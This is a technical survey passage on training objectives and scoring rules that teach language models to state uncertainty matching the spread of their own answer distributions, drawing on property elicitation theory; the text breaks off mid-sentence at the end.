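# Training objectives for recovering uncertainty over a language model's output distribution

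## Background: the answer distribution, its spread, and how models are trained

A large language model writes text one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one), drawing each token at random from probabilities it computes from the text so far. Asking the same question a hundred times can therefore produce a hundred different replies. For some questions, nearly all the replies give the same answer, while for others the answers vary widely. Someone who reads a single reply can't tell which is the case unless the reply indicates it, for example by saying "I'm about 70% sure". Researchers have been trying for some years to train models to make such statements informative. How well a training method can do this depends on the information available to its loss function and on what "70% sure" refers to, which is not fully settled.

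### One question, two models

Take a question with four options, A to D, and two models that choose among them with these probabilities:

$$p_1 = (0.90,\ 0.04,\ 0.03,\ 0.03), \qquad p_2 = (0.30,\ 0.25,\ 0.25,\ 0.20).$$

Both models answer A more often than anything else, but one almost always does and the other is close to guessing. *SAGE* (Shi, Zhang and Ye, 2026) uses this pair to argue that one response cannot reveal the spread of the distribution it came from.

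Neither model really emits letters with fixed probabilities, of course. It emits texts: "A", or "The answer is A", or three paragraphs of reasoning that end in A. The *response distribution* is the set of probabilities that a model gives to all the texts it could produce for one prompt at fixed sampling settings. Merging the texts that give the same answer turns it into the *answer distribution*. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, write the merging step as a function $B$ that maps each text $y$ to an answer, so that the probability of answer $a$ to prompt $x$ is

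$$p(a \mid x) = \sum_{y\,:\,B(y)=a} \pi_\theta(y \mid x),$$

where $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives to the whole text. For most open questions they had a second language model do the merging, so that "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" count as one answer.

The answer distribution depends on the sampling settings, mainly temperature, which sharpens the token probabilities when it is below 1 and flattens them when it is above 1. If the answer is a single letter, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 squares every probability and rescales the results to sum to 1, so the 0.90 in $p_1$ becomes 0.996. Shi and colleagues sample at 0.7 and Nakkiran and colleagues at 1, so they would measure different spreads for the same model.

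*Spread* means how far the answer distribution is from putting all its probability on one answer. The classic measure is entropy, $H(p) = -\sum_a p(a)\log p(a)$, which is in nats when the logarithm is natural. The *collision probability*, $\sum_a p(a)^2$, is the chance that two independent samples give the same answer. The *top-answer frequency*, $\max_a p(a)$, is the share of the most common answer.

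| | $p_1$ | $p_2$ | four equal options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy (nats) | 0.43 | 1.38 | 1.39 |
| Collision probability | 0.81 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| Top-answer frequency | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.25 |

Entropy rises with the spread, while the other two measures fall. All three agree about $p_1$ and $p_2$, but they can disagree about other distributions. A model that splits evenly between two options has a top-answer frequency of 0.50, and so does a model that gives one option half its probability and divides the rest equally among three others, but their entropies are 0.69 and 1.24. When free-text answers are merged by meaning, the entropy is usually called *semantic entropy*.

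### What "uncertainty" can refer to

The spread depends only on the model, so we can measure it from samples without an answer key. The *correctness probability*, the chance that an answer is right, also depends on the key. If the right answer is A, a fresh sample from $p_1$ is right with probability 0.90. If the right answer is B, that probability falls to 0.04, but the spread stays the same. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) treats this expected accuracy over a model's own outputs as something a confidence score should match. This expected accuracy differs from the chance that the particular answer the model has given is right.

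Spread also comes from the training data, because writers disagree and many requests have more than one good answer. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A model should know about the misconception but should not assert it in half of its replies. A model that copied its data perfectly would do so, and its 50–50 spread would accurately reflect what people believe without indicating which answer is true.

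A model can give consistent but wrong answers on many questions, as with $p_1$ when B is the right answer. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed runs in which 53 graduate-course participants drew 50 samples per question from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, partly on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level questions with four options. GPT-4.1 gave the same letter in at least 80% of its samples on 77% of the entries, and that letter was wrong on 48% of those entries. Samples from the smaller GPT-4.1 mini agreed less (82% on average, against 89%), but its majority answer was right slightly more often. These are 2025 models, so the 48% is no guide to current error rates.

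Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) found some support for that reading in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*. They estimated a model's preference among the wrong options of each question from some of the model's runs, then simulated independent draws with that preference. On Ding's GPQA data, the simulation reproduced 81% to 93% of the agreement in runs where the majority was wrong. On five models with downloadable weights, it reproduced nearly all of it. So the agreement mostly comes from an answer distribution that peaks at a wrong answer, and drawing more samples would only confirm that peak. On AIME, a mathematics competition with integer answers, the simulation reproduced less of the agreement for GPT-4.1 models, 59% to 78%, and differences between runs could account for the rest.

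*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) calls a model's most likely response a *self-consistent error* if it is wrong and 15 samples all match it in meaning. Across nine Qwen and Llama models, self-consistent errors did not become rarer as model size increased, but errors that varied between samples did. Semantic entropy separated self-consistent errors from right answers no better than chance. The definition nearly guarantees this last result, because it selects errors with almost no spread, but it does not guarantee the trend with size.

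A model that learned to state its spread perfectly would therefore state low uncertainty on these questions. Shi and colleagues concede this and present their method as a complement to training on correctness.

Spread can also indicate correctness. Nakkiran and colleagues ran over 650 evaluations on trivia and mathematics questions and compared the frequency of the top answer with how often it was right. For base models, which have been trained only on raw text, the two matched well when the model answered directly. They matched less well after later training with preferences or rewards. They also diverged when base models reasoned step by step on mathematics. On grade-school problems, the most common answer was then almost always right, even though it often had only a weak plurality.

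### Stating the spread and changing it

Training can aim to leave the answer distribution unchanged and have the model describe it. *Self-reflective Uncertainties* (Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues, 2025) describes this goal. When asked for the main city of France, the paper's ideal model replies that it is 75% sure of Paris but that Toulouse or Marseille is also possible, because its own samples divide that way. In the running example, the model with $p_1$ should report little uncertainty and the model with $p_2$ a lot. Only this *stated uncertainty*, a number or phrase inside the response, needs to change.

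Training can instead target the distribution itself. Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, start from requests like "tell me a random city", where a model that nearly always names the same city has failed even though every reply is valid. They train on prompts that ask for one random number from a specified distribution, with the aim of making the model's samples follow that distribution. This training doesn't involve stated uncertainty. If the request were "pick a letter from A to D at random", $p_2$ would be nearly ideal and $p_1$ would be far from it.

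The two aims are easy to confuse because both are called calibration. They can also interfere with each other, because the same parameters produce both the answer and the statement about it. An update meant to change the statement may also shift the answers, and therefore the spread that the statement was meant to describe.

### What goes into the training objectives

Developers first train a model to predict the next token in a very large body of text, and then adjust it on smaller amounts of material. *Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) does the adjusting with example responses. It minimises

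$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big], \qquad \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset and $y_t$ the token at position $t$. (Some versions divide by the length of the response.) Each term contains one prompt and one response, which makes this a *pointwise* objective. The response often comes from a person or another model, in which case it isn't even a sample from the distribution whose spread is at issue.

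*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, is a *pairwise* objective: it uses a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$ to the same prompt. The derivation assumes that every response has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$, and that people prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability $\sigma(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))$, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. This is the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose a developer wants high reward but puts a penalty of weight $\beta$ on drifting from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model as SFT left it. The best possible model is then proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$. Solving for $r$ and putting the result into the Bradley–Terry formula makes the unknown normalising constant cancel, and what remains is a loss on the model itself:

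$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h(y_w)-h(y_l)\,]\big)\Big].$$

Here $h(y)$ is the log-probability of response $y$ under the model in training minus its log-probability under the reference model. When training starts from the reference model, $h$ is initially 0 for both responses and the loss is $\log 2$. The loss falls as the model raises the probability of $y_w$ relative to that of $y_l$. Each term in the loss depends on two responses, a label for the winner, and the probabilities both models give to those responses.

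*Group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), is a reinforcement learning method. It samples $G$ responses to one prompt from a recent copy of the model, $\pi_{\text{old}}$, gives each a reward $r_i$, and converts the rewards into *advantages* by comparing them within the group:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

In the whole-response form that the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives, training then maximises

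$$\mathcal{J}_{\text{GRPO}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big(\min\big(\rho_iA_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_i,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)A_i\big)-\beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big)\right],\quad \rho_i=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i\mid x)}.$$

The clipping limits how much any one response can gain from a single update, and the last term is again a penalty for drift.

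Suppose A is right, a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and the group has ten responses. A typical group from $p_1$ has nine right answers, with advantages of +0.33 each, and one wrong answer at −3. A typical group from $p_2$ has three right answers at +1.53 each and seven wrong ones at −0.65. GRPO's updates therefore differ between the two models, but GRPO uses the group only to normalize rewards, and each reward here depends on a single response. Training on the spread would require a *group-level target*, which is a quantity computed from several responses to one prompt, such as the entropy of their answers, and then used to train on that prompt. The reward $r_i$ could include such a target, but GRPO doesn't define one.

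### Scoring a stated uncertainty

Most evaluations turn the stated uncertainty into a confidence $q_i$ between 0 and 1 and compare it with a label $c_i$, which is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. The *Brier score* is the average squared difference, $\frac1N\sum_i(q_i-c_i)^2$, and lower is better. On four-option questions, a model that guesses at random and always states 25% has an expected score of 0.1875, which *ConfidenceBench* (2026) gives as a reference point.

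The Brier score is a *proper scoring rule*, meaning that its expected value is best when the stated probabilities are the true ones. It is in fact strictly proper, as nothing else does equally well. *Calibration in Context* (2026) states the condition for scores where lower is better. Write $\bar S(q;p)$ for the average score of a forecaster who states $q$ when the outcomes really follow $p$. Then a strictly proper score satisfies

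$$\bar S(p;p)<\bar S(q;p)\quad\text{whenever } q\neq p.$$

In the binary case, if an answer is right with probability $c$ and the model states $q$, the expected squared-gap score is $c(1-q)^2+(1-c)q^2=(q-c)^2+c(1-c)$, which has its only minimum at $q=c$. This fails if the score uses the absolute gap instead. With $c=0.7$, the expected score is then 0.42 if the model honestly states 0.7, but only 0.30 if it falsely claims certainty by stating 1.

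With several options, the Brier score sums the squared gaps over all of them. If the outcome follows $p$ and the forecaster states $p$, the expected score is $1-\sum_a p(a)^2$, or one minus the collision probability. This is 0.187 for $p_1$ and 0.745 for $p_2$. Under the logarithmic score, $-\log p(Y)$, which is also strictly proper, the same forecaster's expected score is the entropy of $p$.

*Expected calibration error* (ECE) sorts the answers into $M$ bins by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

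$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\operatorname{acc}(B_m)-\operatorname{conf}(B_m)\big|.$$

*Blockwise Advantage Estimation for Multi-Objective RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that ECE depends on where the bins lie. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) raises a worse problem: a model can bring ECE close to zero by stating its overall accuracy every time. A model that is right on 60% of questions and always reports 60% confidence has an ECE of zero, but its confidence gives no information about any particular answer. Its Brier score is 0.24. *Calibration in Context* splits the expected score into miscalibration, minus discrimination, plus the overall unpredictability of the outcomes. The first two terms are zero for this model, so the third accounts for the full 0.24.

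*Rank correlation* measures discrimination, which ECE does not measure. Spearman's version correlates the ranks of two sets of numbers instead of their values, so it ignores scale and runs from −1 to 1. For example, a model that states 51% confidence on the questions it gets wrong and 52% on those it gets right ranks them perfectly. In Ding's data, the rank correlation between GPT-4.1's agreement with itself and the correctness of its majority answer on GPQA was 0.20, so agreement was only weakly informative about correctness.

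All of these metrics can also be computed against the measured spread instead of the right-or-wrong label, and papers don't always make clear which they used. Shi and colleagues describe their Brier score as a check against "empirical reliability" and report 0.020 on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. They probably computed it against the measured spread, because about a quarter of the model's more confident answers there were wrong, and squared differences from right-or-wrong labels could hardly average so little. A stated uncertainty could therefore score this well even on a question that the model consistently answers wrong.

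## The argument that one response cannot reveal the spread behind it

Shi and colleagues use the pair $p_1$ and $p_2$ to argue that neither supervised fine-tuning nor preference optimisation can teach a model to state its spread. They call the problem "distributional blindness". Their argument has four premises:

1. The right stated uncertainty for a prompt $x$ is a function of the whole response distribution, $t^\star(x)=T(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x))$. Entropy is one such function.
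2. A response-level loss depends only on the prompt, one response $y$, and the uncertainty $u$ stated with it.
3. The same triple $(x,y,u)$ can come from a model with $p_1$ or from a model with $p_2$. Either could answer A and add "I'm 10% unsure".
4. The right uncertainty is low for $p_1$ and high for $p_2$.

The loss therefore has the same value in both cases, although $u$ can be right in at most one. Shi and colleagues conclude that such a loss cannot identify the right uncertainty.

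The argument also applies to preference pairs. Suppose the preferred response answers A and the rejected one answers B. Two draws give one A and one B with probability 0.07 under $p_1$ and 0.15 under $p_2$, so the pair could come from either model. The label records which response is better but not how often the model gives each one. On this view, response-level training can change the wording of a model's uncertainty statements, or make them all more or less confident, but cannot make them track the spread.

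The first premise is a choice of aim, and someone who wanted stated uncertainty to track correctness would choose a different one. If we accept the aim, the argument's weak points are its list of what the loss depends on and its inference from one triple to a whole course of training.

### Averaging over many draws

Both models can produce the same triple, but the model with $p_1$ answers A three times as often as the model with $p_2$. Someone who initially thought the two models equally likely should be 75% confident in $p_1$ after seeing a single A. A single B would be stronger evidence for $p_2$, which produces B about six times as often as $p_1$. So one draw is weak evidence about the spread, and training combines the evidence from many draws by minimising an average over them.

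Suppose a model must state, before it answers, the probability $u$ that its answer will be A. The loss is the Brier score of that statement, which is $(u-1)^2$ if the answer is A and $u^2$ otherwise.

| Stated $u$ | Loss when the answer is A | Average loss under $p_1$ | Average loss under $p_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.57 |
| 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.21 |

The loss on an answer of A is the same for both models, as the argument requires, but the average loss is lowest at $u=0.90$ under $p_1$ and at $u=0.30$ under $p_2$. Two models can therefore have the same loss on a given instance and still learn to output different numbers.

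If the model stated $u$ after answering, it could achieve zero loss by stating 1 after every A and 0 after everything else. The number would then describe the answer just given, not the distribution. To avoid this, either the model must state $u$ before answering, or $u$ must be scored against a second draw. Shi and colleagues' format for trivia questions puts the uncertainty after the answer, so their objection is stronger there than the table suggests.

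*XU-RS* (2026) gives a similar-looking example in which averaging doesn't help, for models that assign probability to sets of answers. One prediction puts all its probability on the full set of four answers, which represents complete ignorance. Another puts 1/4 on each answer separately. If we divide the full set's probability evenly among its members, both predictions give every answer 1/4. A loss that depends only on those four numbers is then the same for both predictions whichever answer is right, so averaging it cannot separate them. According to the paper, this example doesn't rule out learning useful uncertainty from answer labels. Its own training objective includes a further term that depends on the sets.

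The case of $p_1$ and $p_2$ is different because the two distributions produce different mixtures of answers. The loss that Baldelli and colleagues use to make samples follow a specified distribution also relies on averaging. The full loss is a sum over all valid outputs, but they estimate it from a single sampled answer at each step. However, they know the target distribution in advance, and a trainer who wants to measure a model's own spread does not.

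The averaging reply also assumes enough draws for each prompt. *Escaping the Mode Lottery* (2026) notes that the convention is one response per prompt, which exposes a model to only a small part of the possible responses. Adding prompts reduces uncertainty about which prompts occur, while adding responses to the same prompt reduces uncertainty about how its responses vary. The paper derives the best number of responses per prompt from the ratio of these two kinds of variance and the relative resources needed for each additional prompt and response.

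With one response per prompt, the average is over different prompts, so the result depends on whether the model can distinguish them. Suppose half of the prompts produce $p_1$ and the other half $p_2$. If something in the model's internal state distinguishes the two kinds, the loss above still leads to 0.90 on one and 0.30 on the other. If no information available to the statement distinguishes them, the best single number is 0.60, which is wrong for every prompt. This error comes from the limits of what the model can work out about a prompt, not from the loss.

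Shi and colleagues' second premise also doesn't specify where the label comes from. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate whatever uncertainty statement the trainer supplies, and the trainer may have computed that statement from many samples. In *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025) sampled ten solutions to each problem and used the share that reached the correct answer as the confidence label. Shi and colleagues cite this method as an example of response-level training, but its labels contain information about correctness from a group of samples. Shi and colleagues' own supervised baselines also turn a group-level target into an uncertainty statement for the model to imitate. The objection still applies to labels made without using a group of samples.

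### Reading the response's probability

Besides the triple, a trainer usually has the model's log-probability for the response, $\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, because it is needed to compute a gradient. Its negative is called *surprisal*. If the whole response is the letter A, its surprisal is $-\log 0.90=0.11$ nats under $p_1$ and $-\log 0.30=1.20$ nats under $p_2$, so this fourth number distinguishes the two cases even though their triples are identical.

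Surprisal is directly related to spread, because its average over the model's own samples is by definition the entropy of the response distribution:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[-\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=H\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

One sampled response therefore gives an unbiased estimate of the entropy. *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs* (Aichberger, Schweighofer and Hochreiter, 2024) describes averaging over several samples as the standard way to estimate it. If a model states a number $u$ before it answers and the loss is $(u+\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x))^2$, with the log-probability treated as a fixed target, the average loss is lowest when $u$ equals the entropy. This is a counterexample to the claim that no loss on single responses can identify a measure of spread.

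The identity requires the responses to come from the model whose entropy is being measured. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) states the same condition for single tokens, where the expected surprise of a token equals the entropy of the preceding output distribution when the model generated the text itself. If the responses follow $p_2$ but the trainer scores them under $p_1$, the average surprisal is 2.41 nats, which matches neither model's entropy (0.43 and 1.38 nats). The same mismatch occurs when a model is fine-tuned on text written by people or other models.

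A single estimate can also be far off. Under $p_1$, surprisal is 0.11 nats nine times in ten and more than 3 otherwise, so it is never close to the entropy of 0.43. Its standard deviation is 0.99 nats, compared with 0.14 under $p_2$. Aichberger and colleagues simulated small artificial distributions, with a vocabulary of 20 tokens and texts four tokens long, and found that entropy estimates varied substantially even when computed from several samples.

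The trainer can reduce the noise without drawing more texts. At each position, the model computes probabilities for every possible next token, so the trainer can calculate the entropy of that choice exactly instead of using the surprisal of the token drawn. Adding these entropies along a sampled text gives another unbiased estimate of the whole text's entropy. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) uses this method for the next stretch of a text and reports very low variance with two to four samples. In *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) apply the same idea to the drift penalty in reinforcement learning, which practitioners already estimate from the log-probabilities of sampled texts. They prove that the variance can't be higher than that of the simple estimate and report that the method needs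 no extra computation.

When the response is a single letter, the trainer can avoid sampling noise altogether. The model computes all four probabilities before it draws A, so the trainer can read $p_1$ or $p_2$ in full from one pass. The spread in Shi and colleagues' central example is therefore available without a second response.

The token probabilities in a single response usually stop revealing the spread of answers once the model reasons before answering, because the probabilities at the answer position then depend on the reasoning already written. Suppose a model is equally likely to take either of two lines of reasoning. One ends in A with probability 0.99 and in B otherwise, and the other ends in B with probability 0.99 and in A otherwise. On either line, the entropy at the answer position is only 0.06 nats, while the entropy of the answer distribution is 0.69 nats. *The Stepwise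 Informativeness Assumption* (2026) keeps the two quantities separate. It defines an answer distribution for each piece of reasoning and estimates it by sampling 16 continuations from that point. Shi and colleagues have their models reason before answering mathematics and multiple-choice questions, so a reading at the final letter would miss disagreement between lines of reasoning.

Training methods do not necessarily use this information. Supervised fine-tuning computes a response's log-probability, but its loss does not compare that number with the stated uncertainty. DPO uses log-probabilities only relative to a reference model, so at the start of training the two models' log-probabilities cancel, however wide the spread is.

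A preference method can still use the information when it builds the pairs. *Direct Confidence Alignment* (Zhang, Mayowa and colleagues, 2025) copies a response and replaces the stated confidence in the copy with the probability of the answer token. DPO then trains the model to prefer the copy. Shi and colleagues list this among the methods that lack enough information, but its target is 0.90 for an A from $p_1$ and 0.30 for an A from $p_2$. The average target over sampled answers equals the collision probability, though a single target isn't quite a measure of spread, since an unlikely B from $p_1$ would get 0.04.

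Using the information did not always bring stated confidence closer to token probability. The average gap between them fell from 9.9 to 5.0 percentage points for Gemma-2-9B, but it rose from 23.0 to 48.9 for Mistral-7B and from 38.7 to 44.0 for Llama-3.2-3B. Even Gemma's improvement may partly be a drift towards high confidence, because most of its values were already above 90%.

### Several wordings of one answer

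Surprisal measures the entropy of texts, while spread concerns answers. Since every text $y$ gives exactly one answer $a$, its probability is $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=p(a\mid x)\,\pi_\theta(y\mid a,x)$, where the last factor is the probability of that wording among all wordings of the same answer. Taking negative logarithms and averaging gives

$$\underbrace{H(Y\mid x)}_{\text{texts}}=\underbrace{H(A\mid x)}_{\text{answers}}+\underbrace{\sum_a p(a\mid x)\,H(Y\mid a,x)}_{\text{average over wordings}}.$$

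*What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) similarly splits the divergence between two response distributions, using perspectives on a question instead of answers. It notes that moving probability between paraphrases leaves each perspective's total probability unchanged. This can still change a text's surprisal a great deal.

Suppose the model with $p_1$ has three equally likely ways of wording each answer, one of which is "The answer is" followed by the letter. The model with $p_2$ always uses that wording.

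| | $p_1$, three wordings | $p_2$, one wording |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "The answer is A" | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Surprisal of that text (nats) | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| Entropy over answers | 0.43 | 1.38 |
| Average entropy of wordings | 1.10 | 0 |
| Entropy over texts | 1.53 | 1.38 |

The prompt, the response, the stated uncertainty and the log-probability can now all be identical, so Shi and colleagues' argument also applies to the longer list. Averaging makes the problem worse here, because the model that nearly always answers A has the higher average surprisal. Using surprisal as the training target would teach that model to state more uncertainty than the model that is close to guessing.

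*Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) gives an example in which even the average surprisal of the responses is the same for two models. One model answers "Paris", "Rome" and "London" with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the other gives the same probabilities to "Paris", "It's Paris" and "London". This average, the entropy over texts, is 0.94 nats for both. When answers with the same meaning are merged, the entropy stays at 0.94 nats for the first model but falls to 0.33 for the second.

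Recovering the surprisal of the answer itself would require adding up the probabilities of all its wordings, and a single text supplies only one term of that sum. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) notes that sampling provides sequence probabilities without extra computation, but they cover only the texts the model generated, which may be a tiny fraction of the total. Surprisal also grows with length. Kuhn and colleagues observe that dividing by length assumes that longer responses are no more uncertain than shorter ones. The division also doesn't separate uncertainty about the wording from uncertainty about the answer. A fixed format with one possible text per answer solves the problem but rules out free reasoning.

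The effect of wording varies between studies. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues used both kinds of entropy to predict which sentence-length answers were wrong. They scored the predictions by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. Across 30 combinations of tasks and models, entropy over meanings scored 0.790 and length-normalised entropy over texts scored 0.691, both computed from ten samples. In Aichberger and colleagues' tests, counting samples by meaning beat entropy over texts by only about 0.02 for short phrases and 0.04 for full sentences, which fits the idea that longer answers can be worded in more ways.

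In the same tests, a single response was quite informative. Aichberger and colleagues generated one response by always choosing the most probable next token and used its surprisal as the uncertainty score. This score averaged 0.721, against 0.707 for the best measure based on ten samples. The response approximates the model's most likely text and isn't a random draw, so its surprisal estimates a different quantity from entropy. The benchmark also tests how well a score predicts correctness, which a score can do without tracking the spread closely. Still, the result makes it hard to claim that one response and its probability reveal nothing useful.

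Shi and colleagues' argument establishes a limit on what a single instance can reveal, but so far it places no general limit on pointwise training. One triple does not determine the spread, and adding the response's log-probability is not enough when an answer has several wordings. If the loss ignores likelihoods, a model can learn about the spread only from averages over sampled answers. The table of losses showed that such averages recover the probability of a named answer. Whether they can also recover entropy or collision probability is a question for the theory of elicitable statistics.

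## How many samples each measure of spread requires

If we score a stated number against sampled answers, training recovers the spread only when the spread is the best number to state. *Property elicitation*, a field shared by statistics and economics, studies when this happens. Let a loss $L(r,y)$ compare a report $r$ with an observation $y$. Frongillo and Kash (2018), in *Elicitation Complexity of Statistical Properties*, say that the loss *elicits* a statistic $\Gamma$ if, for every distribution $p$ under consideration,

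$$\{\Gamma(p)\}=\arg\min_r\ \mathbb{E}_{Y\sim p}\big[L(r,Y)\big],$$

so that $\Gamma(p)$ is the only report with the lowest expected loss. Here $r$ is the number a language model states and $y$ is an answer sampled from it, after merging different wordings.

### One observation

Squared loss elicits the mean. For a numerical observation,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r-Y)^2\big]=(r-\mathbb{E}[Y])^2+\operatorname{Var}(Y),$$

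and only the first term depends on $r$. Answers like A and B aren't numbers, but we can write 1 for A and 0 for everything else, and the mean is then the probability of A. That is why the table of losses in the last section recovered 0.90 and 0.30. Absolute loss, $|r-Y|$, elicits the median instead. If an outcome is 1 with probability 0.7, its median is 1, which explains why scoring by the absolute gap rewarded a false claim of certainty.

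Not every statistic has such a loss. A *level set* is the set of all distributions that share one value of a statistic. Frongillo and Kash credit Osband with showing that an elicitable statistic must have convex level sets, which means that if two distributions share a value, every mixture of them must have that value too. To see why, suppose $r$ is the best report under both $p$ and $p'$. The expected loss under a mixture is a weighted average of the expected losses under $p$ and $p'$. Since $r$ minimises both, it is also the best report under the mixture.

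A model that always answers A and another that always answers B both have entropy 0, collision probability 1 and top-answer frequency 1. Their even mixture has entropy 0.69, and its collision probability and top-answer frequency are both 0.5. All three measures therefore fail the test, so no loss that compares one stated number with one sampled answer elicits any of them. Variance also fails, because "always 0" and "always 1" both have variance 0 while their even mixture has variance 0.25. Shi and colleagues are right about losses of this narrow kind.

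A model could avoid this by outputting more than one number. The variance equals $\mathbb{E}[Y^2]-\mathbb{E}[Y]^2$, and squared loss elicits both $\mathbb{E}[Y^2]$ and $\mathbb{E}[Y]$, so two numbers are enough. Frongillo and Kash call the fewest numbers needed to elicit a statistic its *elicitation complexity*. They show that with $K$ possible answers, entropy and collision probability both have complexity $K-1$, the same as the whole distribution.

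Mixing two different distributions with equal entropy always gives a higher entropy. Suppose a loss elicits a list of numbers that determines the entropy. If two different distributions produced the same list, their mixture would also produce it, because the distributions that produce a given list form a convex set. The mixture would then have the same entropy, which is impossible. Each distribution must therefore have its own list, which takes $K-1$ numbers for $K$ possible answers. The proof needs a regularity condition, because otherwise a single real number could encode the whole distribution in its digits. A question with four options needs three numbers, which is manageable, but an open question may need thousands.

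Top-answer frequency is much cheaper if the model also names the answer it has in mind. One loss from the family that Frongillo and Kash derive is

$$L\big((a,r),Y\big)=r^2-2r\,\mathbb{1}\{Y=a\},$$

where $\mathbb{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. For a given answer $a$, the best $r$ is $p(a)$ and the expected loss is then $-p(a)^2$, so the model does best by naming its most common answer. The ordinary Brier score doesn't work here. Under $p_1$, naming A and stating 0.90 costs 0.09 on average, but naming C and stating 0.03 costs only 0.03, because it is easy to be right that a rare answer won't appear. The loss above avoids this by subtracting 1 from the Brier score whenever the sampled answer matches the named one.

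### Two observations

Casalaina-Martin, Frongillo and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Observation Elicitation*, allow the loss to depend on several independent draws from the same distribution. Half the squared difference between two draws has the variance as its mean, so the loss

$$L(r,y_1,y_2)=\Big(r-\tfrac12(y_1-y_2)^2\Big)^2$$

elicits the variance with a single number. If we number the options A to D from 1 to 4, the variance is 0.39 for $p_1$ and 1.23 for $p_2$. This measure suits numerical answers only. If we swapped the numbers for A and B, the variance of $p_1$ would fall to 0.19 although the model's behaviour would be the same.

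For answers without a numerical scale, the loss can check whether the two draws agree:

$$L(r,y_1,y_2)=\big(r-\mathbb{1}\{y_1=y_2\}\big)^2 .$$

The mean of the indicator is the collision probability, $s$. The expected loss is $(r-s)^2+s(1-s)$, with its only minimum at $r=s$.

| Stated $r$ | Loss if the draws match | Loss if they differ | Average under $p_1$ | Average under $p_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
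| 0.81 | 0.04 | 0.66 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| 0.26 | 0.55 | 0.07 | 0.46 | 0.19 |

Casalaina-Martin and colleagues state the result for the 2-norm, the square root of the collision probability. The report needs $K-1$ numbers with one observation, but only one number with two observations. More generally, $k$ observations recover the chance that $k$ draws all agree. When there are at least three possible answers, $k-1$ observations are not enough to recover this chance from a single-number report that varies smoothly with the distribution.

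Two draws are also enough to train a model to choose the right phrase. Suppose "I'm sure" scores 0.5 if two fresh draws match and -0.5 if they differ, while "I'm unsure" always scores 0. "I'm sure" then has the higher expected score exactly when the collision probability is above 0.5. One draw wouldn't be enough, because "I'm sure" is the right phrase for both "always A" and "always B" but may not be for a mixture of the two. Casalaina-Martin and colleagues give a version with three categories, for distributions close to uniform, far from uniform and in between.

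Elicitation theory treats the answer distribution as fixed. If training on the score can also change the answers, it can reduce the loss by narrowing their spread instead of describing it, because the lowest possible average loss, $s(1-s)$, is zero for a model that always gives the same answer.

### Confidence in the answer just given

Models usually state their confidence after answering, and readers take it to be about that answer. Suppose the model answers $a$ and states $q$, and the trainer then draws one fresh response to the same prompt and computes

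$$\big(q-\mathbb{1}\{Y'=a\}\big)^2,$$

where $Y'$ is the fresh answer. This is a Brier score, so the best $q$ is the model's own probability of giving the answer $a$. The model with $p_1$ should state 0.90 after answering A but 0.04 after answering B, while the model with $p_2$ should state 0.30 after A.

The fresh draw must be independent of the original response, because if the trainer compared the answer with itself, the best $q$ would always be 1. The comparison uses merged answers, so it recovers $p(a)$ without adding up the probabilities of all the wordings.

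The statistic that the score recovers depends on whether the model states its number before or after answering. If the number comes after the answer and can depend on it, the score elicits $p(a)$. If the model must state $q$ first, the best choice is the average of $p(a)$ over its own answers, which is the collision probability.

### Entropy from answer labels

Suppose a trainer draws $n$ answers and computes some number $T$ from their labels. The expected value is

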